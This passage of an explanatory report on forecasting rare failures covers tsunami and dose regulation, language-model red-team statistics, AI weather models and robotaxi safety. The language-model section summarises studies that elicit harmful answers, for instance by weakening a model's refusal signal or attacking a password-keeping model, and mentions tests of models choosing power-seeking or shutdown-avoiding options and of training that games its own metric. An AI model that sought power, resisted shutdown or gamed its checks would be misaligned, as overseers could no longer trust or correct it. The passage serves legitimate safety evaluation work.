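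The objection about ambiguity is reasonable, but it does not address the risk. The planned stricter measures near the dose limit should prevent the largest increases, but they protect less against a small rise in the doses of many workers, which would still add up to extra cancers if cancer risk rises linearly with dose.

### The case for simple fixed rules

The NRC's argument for fixed limits applies well beyond radiation, and legislators have used fixed thresholds in AI laws for similar reasons. A dose limit is the same for every operator. An inspector can check compliance by comparing two numbers, and an operator knows in advance what the regulator requires.

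A simple rule also gives an analyst fewer ways to steer the result. Chubu could choose among thousands of simulated waves, and the NRA saw only the 20 that Chubu submitted. Abe's formula for tsunami height has a single input, the magnitude, so two engineers who agree on the magnitude must get the same height, and anyone can repeat the calculation in a minute. The answer is cruder than a simulation's, but an error in it is easier to find because there is only one input to check.

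At Fukushima, a crude rule would have worked better than a refined one. When the ministry in charge of nuclear power asked about a tsunami twice the calculated height, TEPCO's doubled figure was 10 m, exactly ground level around Units 1 to 4. If the ministry had made this a requirement, TEPCO would have had to protect the pumps and look closely at what stood just above the water. The factor of two had no seismological basis, but it was useful because nobody could remove it by arguing that the plates off Fukushima slipped quietly.

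Synolakis and Kânoğlu prefer to assume that the region's largest known earthquake can happen anywhere along the coast. This practice is simple in the same way, and it prevents the analyst from dividing the trench into segments and assigning a small maximum earthquake to the one next to the plant. It would have led to a much higher design tsunami at Daiichi, though the assumed earthquake would still have been smaller than magnitude 9.

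If a simple rule sets a fixed number and that number is wrong, it is wrong at every plant, and it does not change when knowledge does. Doubling the calculated tsunami height covers an error of only 0.6 in earthquake magnitude, and the error at Daiichi was more than 1. Operators may also stop improving safety once they meet the number, which the ALARA duty discourages. A rule is not independent of the operator if the operator supplies its inputs. A factor of 1.5 on Hamaoka's ground motion would have multiplied a number that Chubu had already reduced.

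A fixed rule therefore works better as a minimum than as a replacement for analysis. Western European regulators have used one this way since 2014. They expect each plant to withstand natural hazards with a yearly frequency of 1 in 10,000, which requires a hazard curve for the site. Every plant must also withstand a horizontal ground acceleration of at least a tenth of gravity, or about 98 gal, even if its curve gives such shaking a yearly frequency below 1 in 10,000. Analysts can set the design value above this minimum but not below it, whatever the local geology.

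## Forecasting rare failures of language models from small tests

Developers of language models also have to estimate failures rarer than any they have observed, but they count queries rather than years. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a research summary from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that developers may test a model on thousands of queries, while users send it billions every day. By the rule of three, 1,000 test queries without a harmful answer are still compatible with three million harmful answers per billion queries.

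Unlike seismologists, who cannot observe the same century twice, developers of language models can repeat a test. The models generate text partly at random, so a developer can send the same query thousands of times and count the harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. They first took one answer per request, built from the model's most probable words, and then drew 10,000 answers at random.

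| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and over so many trials even rare mistakes add up. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, false alarms alone would put about 63% of requests in the last column. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge errs much less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals, but some of the requests in the last column may still be false alarms.

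### A straight line through the ten worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. It defines a query's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that the query makes the model show an unwanted behaviour in a single trial. A query with *p* = 0.0001 will almost certainly pass one trial, but it is 100 times as likely to produce the behaviour as a query with *p* = 0.000001.

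The forecast takes four steps. The developer first measures *p* for every test query and converts it into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.63 for *p* = 0.000001, −2.22 for *p* = 0.0001 and 0.37 for *p* = 0.5.

Next, the developer ranks the queries. In a test of 1,000, the query with the highest score stands for roughly the worst in 1,000, and the query with the tenth highest for roughly the worst in 100. If *S* is the fraction of queries that score above *ψ*, the third step is to fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

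$$\ln S = a\psi + b$$

Finally, the developer extends the line to the size of the deployment. For the worst of *n* queries, *S* is 1/*n*, and so

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose the one-in-100 query has *p* = 0.000001 and the one-in-1,000 query has *p* = 0.0001. On the line through these two points, the score rises by 0.41 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The last column of the table shows the result if the developer instead extends a straight line through the logarithm of *p*.

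| Query | Score | *p*, from a straight line in the score | *p*, from a straight line in log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Worst in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Worst in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Worst in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | 100% |
| Worst in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | impossible (10,000%) |

Both columns come from straight lines through the same two measurements, but they differ by a factor of 60 at 100,000 queries. One reason to prefer the double logarithm is that it keeps *p* below 100%. Jones and colleagues also argue by analogy with the training of language models, where errors fall along a similar curve as developers use more computing power. Their third reason comes from extreme value theory. They assume that the scores follow a distribution from the family whose tail declines exponentially, with a shape parameter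 *ξ* of zero, and for that family the plotted curve becomes straight far enough into the tail.

Ten scores are too few to confirm this assumption. In the earlier example of an invented harbour, ten exceedances were consistent with any *ξ* from about −0.6 to 0.6. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 also cover only the range from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and a forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line twice as far again on a logarithmic scale. If the one-in-1,000 query had *p* = 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the forecast would fall from 1.7% to 0.03%, and with *p* = 0.001 it would rise to 18%.

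The probability for the single worst query is not always what a developer needs. A developer may want to know what fraction of queries will produce the behaviour routinely, for example more than half the time. This fraction comes from the same line, read in the other direction. Or the developer may want the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send each of *n* queries once:

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

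This chance can be high even if no query is especially dangerous. With 100,000 queries at *p* = 0.00001 each, it is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments small enough to check in full. A version of Claude that does not refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to draw out information about making or handling the substance. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key term of the answer. They then split the rest into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set from the test set alone, and compared the forecast with the true value. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

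For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test set, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln *p*. Over deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, the straight line was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) and the bell curve by 2.4 (a factor of about 250). The next table splits these averages by the size of the test set.

| Test queries | Average error of the straight line (orders of magnitude) | Average error of the log-normal fit |
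|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

A larger test set improves the straight line because the ten highest scores lie further out in the tail. It hardly helps the bell curve, whose shape depends mostly on ordinary queries.

The straight-line forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the true value in 72% of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 on average, a factor of more than 2,000. The forecasts are therefore usually fairly close but sometimes far off, and a developer can't tell which from the forecast alone. Anthropic highlights a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts about 90,000 queries from tests of 900.

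For safety, the direction of the error matters more than its average size, because a forecast that is too low makes a dangerous model look safe. The straight line was too low in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%. The linear model was therefore safer in these tests, because the nonlinear model bends down beyond the data, as the nonlinear alternative to the Gutenberg–Richter relation does at magnitude 9. Jones and colleagues treat the 34% as a bias too, since an unbiased method would be too low half the time.

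The gap between the two methods' errors was wider in forecasts of how many queries would routinely produce a behaviour. The straight line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the bell curve by 3.3 to 4.0. A moderate error in the score of the worst queries becomes a very large error in how rare such queries are, just as a small change in a sea wall's height can greatly change the return period of overtopping.

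Most of these tests measured harm indirectly, using the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This took a single calculation per query, but the same information in other words did not count, so most of the probabilities were tiny. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained the key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much larger, and a probability close to 100% leaves little room for error. Forecasts of whether some query in the deployment would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

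They also tested whether a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 different sets of instructions from its operator. The straight line's average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the bell curve. The gap was smaller on the questions that need a forecast, where no instructions in the test set had made the model choose the bad option. On those, the error was 14 points for the straight line and 18 for the bell curve.

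Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires a factor of a million. They expect the method to extend that far, since the line on a logarithmic plot needs to be only somewhat longer. A straight line on a magnitude–frequency plot is also easy to extend, but the extension can be wrong. Here the risk is that a billion queries in deployment include kinds of query that the test did not.

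### Eleven models and one direction of error

Real prompts gave less reassuring results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The unwanted behaviour, starting a reply with an offensive word, was mild and easy to measure. They tested eleven models with freely available weights, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Six were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and five from Google's Gemma 3 family.

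The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The true worst probability was 5 times the forecast for one Gemma model and 246 times for another, with a median of 28 times. Larger models were neither more nor less predictable. The median error, about 1.4 orders of magnitude, is close to the average error that Jones and colleagues found, but here every forecast underestimated the risk.

The result looks worse than it would be in practice for two reasons. The factors are worst cases, taken at the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest too low. Each forecast also came from only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the test set and barely represented the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum ran a similar measurement on Qwen3-0.6B with larger test sets and deployments ten times the size of the test. The forecast was too low on average with 1,000 prompts, slightly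 too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. A larger test therefore removed the underestimate for this behaviour and this model, but did not make the forecast steadily more accurate.

They explain such reversals by splitting the error in the forecast score into three parts (apart from a remainder that is small for many distributions):

$$\text{forecast} - \text{true value} = T + C - G$$

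*T* is sampling noise. The ten highest scores differ by chance from one test set to another, which changes the slope of the fitted line. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. It is also biased slightly upwards, because the top query in a test is on average rarer than its assigned rank implies. With ten scores and a deployment ten times the size of the test, this bias raises the average forecast as much as making the deployment 2.2 times larger would. Changing the assigned ranks can remove the bias but not the scatter.

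*C* comes from curvature. A straight line overestimates the worst query if the tail flattens beyond the test data and underestimates it if the tail gets steeper. On several scores from WildChat, such as the length of a reply or its toxicity as rated by a program, the forecasts were mostly too high, apparently because the scores approached an upper limit somewhere between the test and the deployment. The straight line is therefore the cautious model for such behaviours. Most of this error falls in the remainder, because *C* measures the bend only at the edge of the test data.

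*G* appears when the deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose such queries make up a fraction *ε* of the total. The chance that a test of *M* queries contains none while a deployment of *N* contains at least one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^M\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right]$$

If *ε* is one in 1,000 and the deployment has 100,000 queries, this chance is 90% for a test of 100 and 37% for a test of 1,000. The ten highest scores may then form a perfectly straight line, but that line describes only the ordinary queries. A tsunami record from a single fault segment has the same limitation.

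Better statistics help only with the first two parts. Fitting the line to more than ten scores makes it less noisy, but brings in less extreme queries and may pick up more curvature. A model with an adjustable *ξ* can fit that curvature. Neither method provides any information about kinds of query that were left out of the test.

### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed. Unlike a seismologist, who cannot change how earthquakes occur, the developer of a language model can change the model. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training it until straight-line extrapolation predicts its rare failures correctly.

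During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment". They fit the line to the test scores, measure how far the worst deployment scores are from it, and adjust the model to reduce that distance. However, training can also correct a forecast that is too low by making the test queries more dangerous. In one experiment without any safeguard, the squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the worst failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that aims to raise a query's risk.

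They tried this in a game in which the model must keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an especially strong attack, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, training reduced the typical forecast error on new passwords from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3. Squared error fell about sixtyfold on average. It fell less than sixfold with ordinary safety training, which lowers every risk score without regard to the forecast, and with a correction that adjusted only the forecast and left the model unchanged. Both kinds of training made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely.

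In a second setting, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into rare traps. Training for forecastability improved the forecast 14-fold, while training the agent just to perform better improved it 15-fold. Forecastability training did better only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, with a 52-fold improvement compared with 26-fold for performance training. A safer model can therefore be easier to forecast without any special training, although the password game shows that developers can't rely on this.

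On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts improved the forecasts, but the trained models no longer gave usable replies and wrote mostly asterisks. The training term meant to preserve normal behaviour had acted at the wrong point in the reply. A gentler version of the method, which also limits how far the risk scores may move, reduced the squared error about threefold, which means the error itself fell by less than half. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 new sets of prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

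The developer also needs many training inputs, including the rare and dangerous kinds, and has to score them at the scale of a deployment. Once a model has learned to behave predictably on those kinds of input, small tests of new inputs of the same kinds become more informative. Schwarzer and Niekum did not test kinds of attack that were missing from the training data, and there is little reason to expect the line to hold for them. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly used scores based on a single word.

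Training against a measurement can also make the measurement less reliable. The score in the password game covered only the start of the reply, so a model could have improved it by revealing the password later. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. This is good evidence that training had not merely moved the leaks later in the reply, but obtaining it required a second test that was not used in training.

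### Making rare failures common in order to count them

Several other methods estimate how often a failure occurs, for one query or a defined range of inputs, instead of forecasting the worst query in a deployment. Plain sampling is too slow for this. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring a probability of about 0.00001 would take roughly a million samples, of which only about ten would be failures.

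Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more frequent, then corrects for this by weighting each one. The weight is *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the normal probability of an outcome *x* and *Q*(*x*) is its probability under the altered sampling. Suppose a failure normally happens once in 100,000 trials, but once in ten under the altered sampling. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001. In 1,000 altered trials, about 100 fail, so their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of 0.00001. The estimate is right on average as long as every failure remains possible under the altered sampling. But if the alteration makes some important failures rarer, the sample will usually miss them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

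Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling over inputs on tiny models with one to four layers. The "failure" they studied was a harmless one, in which the model predicts one particular next token (a word or part of a word). They searched for inputs that led to this token and weighted them by how often such inputs would normally occur. To measure the actual probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and they picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

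They compared this with activation extrapolation, which does not need to find any failures. This method fits a distribution to the numbers that the model calculates internally just before it chooses a word, and estimates the probability of the failure from the distribution's tail. The better of two versions splits each set of numbers into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so the 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial sets. The calculation is valid only if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

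Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but activation extrapolation still beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton see a use for activation extrapolation because some failures are too hard to find by search. For example, a model might fail only when given one secret phrase that nobody could guess. Importance sampling would then give an estimate of zero, while an estimate based on the model's internal workings could in principle still show that the failure is possible.

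Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the same methods and found that for the rarest words the search often found no suitable input, and so gave an estimate of zero. The earlier comparison had made this failure look less severe by adjusting each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Activation extrapolation tended instead to overestimate the probability of rare events.

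Parulekar and Liu propose a method that divides the path to a failure into stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each passed by one in ten of the cases that reach it, and a one-in-ten chance is easy to measure. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older activation method could do better, because it tended to overestimate. The best estimator therefore depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate, and for a catastrophic failure a method that errs high may be preferable to one that is closer on average.

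All of these experiments used artificial inputs and single words. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from ordinary chat models. They kept the query fixed and weakened the internal signal that makes the model refuse. The altered model often gave harmful answers, and they weighted each answer to correct for the difference between the altered and original models. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating a probability of about one in 10,000 took 500 samples.

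The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It is unclear how well it works on the rarest failures, because the comparison left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. The method also doesn't determine which queries to test. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning, the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate measurement for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of how often the model will give harmful answers when millions of users phrase the request in their own way.

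They also forecast the worst case among queries they had not yet measured. If *F*(*τ*) is the fraction of queries with a failure probability of at most *τ*, the chance that the worst of *n* queries exceeds *τ* is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

The forecasts were accurate, but the task was easier than forecasting a real deployment. The researchers mixed 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict the other 70%, so the "deployment" was only a little over twice the size of the test, and most requests probably appeared in both parts in different words. If a developer takes *F* directly from the test results, the formula gives a chance of zero for any level that no test query exceeded. Estimating the chance of exceeding such a level requires an assumption about the tail, such as that it follows a straight line.

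Logit path extrapolation also uses an unsafe copy of the model, but blends the two versions' preferences for the next word in varying proportions. It measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extrapolates to the original model. If a blend with 40% of the original model complies in 10% of trials and one with 60% complies in 1%, a straight line through the logarithms of these rates predicts 0.1% at 80% and 0.01% for the original model. On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling to distinguish requests the model would sometimes fulfil from those it never fulfilled in 100,000 attempts. It also did better than importance sampling. However, the comparison did not test how accurate the method's probabilities are.

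The straight line is only an observed pattern, and it can mislead if the two versions fail in different ways. Suppose the original model's rare failures are mostly of one type and the unsafe copy's are almost all of another. Blending in more of the copy makes only the second type more frequent. Extending the line back to the original model then estimates only its rate of the second type, which is too low because it leaves out most of the model's failures.

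Two other methods do not need an unsafe copy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* uses the original model and focuses more of the sampling on half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare outcome. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also works without access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. It estimates how often ordinary prompts would make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, for ten models with open weights and two leading commercial ones.

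Schwarzer and Niekum object to deliberately provoking failures, because severe ones may be dangerous even during a test. The objection is weak for a chatbot whose harmful text stays on the tester's computer, but stronger for an agent that can send messages or run programs. For such an agent, forecasting from near misses has an advantage, provided the test includes the kinds of situation in which the agent would fail.

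## Learned models outside the range of their training data

Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs match a set of examples, but it does not check the outputs for inputs beyond those examples. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, attribute the problem to the flexibility that lets networks fit data so well. Because a network is built on almost no assumptions about how the data arose, its behaviour is arbitrary where there are no data.

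### How a network continues beyond its data

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, which output the sum of their weighted inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of a unit is flat up to a kink and then a straight slope, so the graph of the whole network is made of straight pieces.

Suppose the force of the wind on a wall equals the square of the wind speed, in suitable units, and an engineer has measured it at speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3. With $r(z)=\max(0,z)$ for a single unit, this small network fits all four measurements exactly:

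$$f(x) = r(x) + 2\,r(x-1) + 2\,r(x-2)$$

Above speed 2 all three units are active, and the formula reduces to the straight line $5x-6$. Adding a fourth unit, $c\,r(x-3)$, would keep the fit perfect for any value of *c*, because the unit outputs zero at every measured speed.

| Model | Speed 3 (measured) | Speed 4 | Speed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with *c* = −5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Network with *c* = 0 | 9 | 14 | 44 |
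| Network with *c* = 5 | 9 | 19 | 79 |
| True force | 9 | 16 | 100 |

Changing *c* does not change the error on any measurement, so training leaves *c* at its random starting value.

Every such network continues in a straight line past its last kink. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved that training a very wide two-layer network produces a function that approaches a straight line in every direction away from the data. In their experiments, ordinary networks often became nearly straight just outside the training range. The extrapolation is correct only if the true relation is also linear there. Wind force grows with the square of the speed, so the straight line is the dangerous model because it underestimates the force by a growing amount. For a quantity that levels off, the straight line would overestimate.

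Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed in 2019 that classification networks can give false confidence far from their training data. In that region, the score for each class changes linearly with distance, usually at a different rate for each class. The gap between the top two scores then grows without limit, and the stated confidence approaches 100%. High confidence is therefore not evidence that an input resembles the training data.

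Real inputs are rarely this far outside the training data. A record-breaking day may exceed past values by a degree or two, and weather networks also contain other kinds of units. The theory therefore does not determine how large the networks' errors will be, so researchers have to measure them.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Learned weather models typically train on ERA5 data from 1979 onwards. ERA5 is a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physics-based simulation. The learned models predict the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, then use each prediction as the input for the next step. They run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the air.

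In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, an AI weather model, can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They created gray swans by deleting every training sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control version, they deleted a quarter of the samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Each copy forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per version.

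The full and control versions forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of their forecasts fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. The version trained without strong storms barely got below 980 hPa. When it started from a cyclone already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the cyclone would weaken. Yet it did as well as the full version on global weather, weak cyclones and the tracks of strong ones, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

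The depleted training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These did not help, probably because such storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that condensing water vapour releases. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed them from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still forecast strengthening for every storm they tested in that ocean, and for 3 of the 13 Pacific storms it did about as well as the full version. Whether an event lies outside a model's range therefore depends on whether the training data contain the same mechanism at that strength, which a check on a single variable can miss.

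### Record-breaking weather

Learned models have had mixed results in case studies of real extremes. They forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than a physics-based model on the Pacific Northwest heatwave of the same year. One of them, GraphCast, also predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, perhaps because its training data included similar storms in other regions.

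*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) counts broken records rather than examining individual cases. The records are the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, for each calendar month in each land grid cell outside Antarctica. ERA5 data for 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events is far smaller.

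The study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The learned models mostly had smaller errors over all the data, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time, especially for forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if a soft cap held the forecasts near the old extremes. The network with *c* = −5 in the wind example has a hard cap of this kind.

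Comparing forecasts only on days with records favours a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had both forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. Training on squared error makes a model output the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one of them. Suppose 36 °C and 42 °C are equally likely and the record is 40 °C. A model that outputs the average, 39 °C, never predicts a record, while a model that picks one of the two temperatures at random predicts a record half the time, which is how often one occurs.

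Averaging can thus explain why the learned models missed records, but not why their errors were larger than those of HRES. On days that reach 42 °C, the average is always 3 degrees off, while the random scenario is off by 0 or 6, which gives it a root mean square error of 4.2 degrees. HRES must have had another advantage, such as its finer grid or a weaker pull towards past values. Unfamiliar weather can't fully explain the larger errors either, because the operational version of GraphCast also did worse than HRES on the records of 2020, a year included in its 2016 to 2021 fine-tuning data.

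The fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together estimate the probability of each outcome. Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble in forecasting land temperatures in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction of the kind many weather services use.

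| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records per forecast record, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The uncorrected physics-based ensemble predicted far too few records, and the correction made it predict too many. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities scored 24% better for accuracy than the uncorrected ensemble's, and the corrected ensemble's scored 14% better.

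These results depend partly on which observations or analysis the forecasts are compared with. The analysis used to start HRES forecasts contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned ensembles no longer led consistently when measured against ERA5. They led again, by 7% to 19%, when measured against 5,778 weather stations, though about half of the station records were still hotter than any of their forecasts.

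The best learned ensembles now appear to forecast heat records like those of 2022 better than the physics-based ensemble does. This doesn't show that they can extrapolate far. The records were relative to 1979–2017, and the models were fine-tuned on data from later years, so some of the record temperatures may have been within the range of their training data. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits on extrapolation. The result of the storm-removal experiment also still holds, because it compared copies of the same model that differed only in their training data.

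### Good averages and hurricane tracks

Average scores contain almost no information about how well a model predicts records. Heat records made up about 0.09% of the land temperatures in the 2020 comparison. If a model's squared error were ten times as large on those cases as on the rest, its overall root mean square error would rise by only about 0.4%.

Hurricane forecasts show that a model can predict one property of an extreme event very well and another less well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles on 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. WeatherNext 2, which the paper calls FGN, predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the cyclones. It also located the strongest winds more accurately. But WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast both underestimated the peak winds for much of the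 forecast period, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

Chalumeau and colleagues also tested forecasts of 106 cyclones from 2021 to 2023. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 predicted the position of 68% of them better than the physics-based ensemble did.

A good track forecast is possible even for an unprecedented storm because the winds that steer it are ordinary. The depleted version of FourCastNet accurately forecast the tracks of Category 5 storms but not their strength. Strength is the harder test, and a season of accurate strength forecasts would be good evidence that a model can forecast storms like those in its training data, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast the first storm stronger than all of them.

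### How many miles without a death

Developers of automated cars can apply the rule of three to distance. If each mile carries the same small, independent chance of a death, then *n* miles without one give a 95% upper bound of 3/*n*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a fleet's rate is lower, its cars need

$$n = \frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

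without a single death. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this figure in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance. If one death occurs on the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

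Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the largest fleet with published figures and has now driven almost the first of these distances. It reports over 270 million miles without a driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas (271 million in Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). At the 2013 death rate for human driving, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, with a 5% chance of none.

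But Waymo's headline results concern injuries. The company reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 under the human benchmark, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the reduction is 95%, but this category combines deaths with injuries, so it doesn't show the fatality rate.

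An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller effect in the same direction. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

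The mileage also comes only from urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), whereas the figure of 1.09 covers all American roads. The rule of three assumes a constant risk, but developers keep changing the software. Miles driven with an older version are evidence about the current one only if the changes did not introduce new ways to fail.

### Near misses and accelerated simulation

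Near misses are far more common than crashes, so engineers use them to estimate the crash rate. A standard measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. An analyst can fit the shortest times with the tail model that flood engineers use for high water, then extend the curve to zero, the value at which the vehicles collide.

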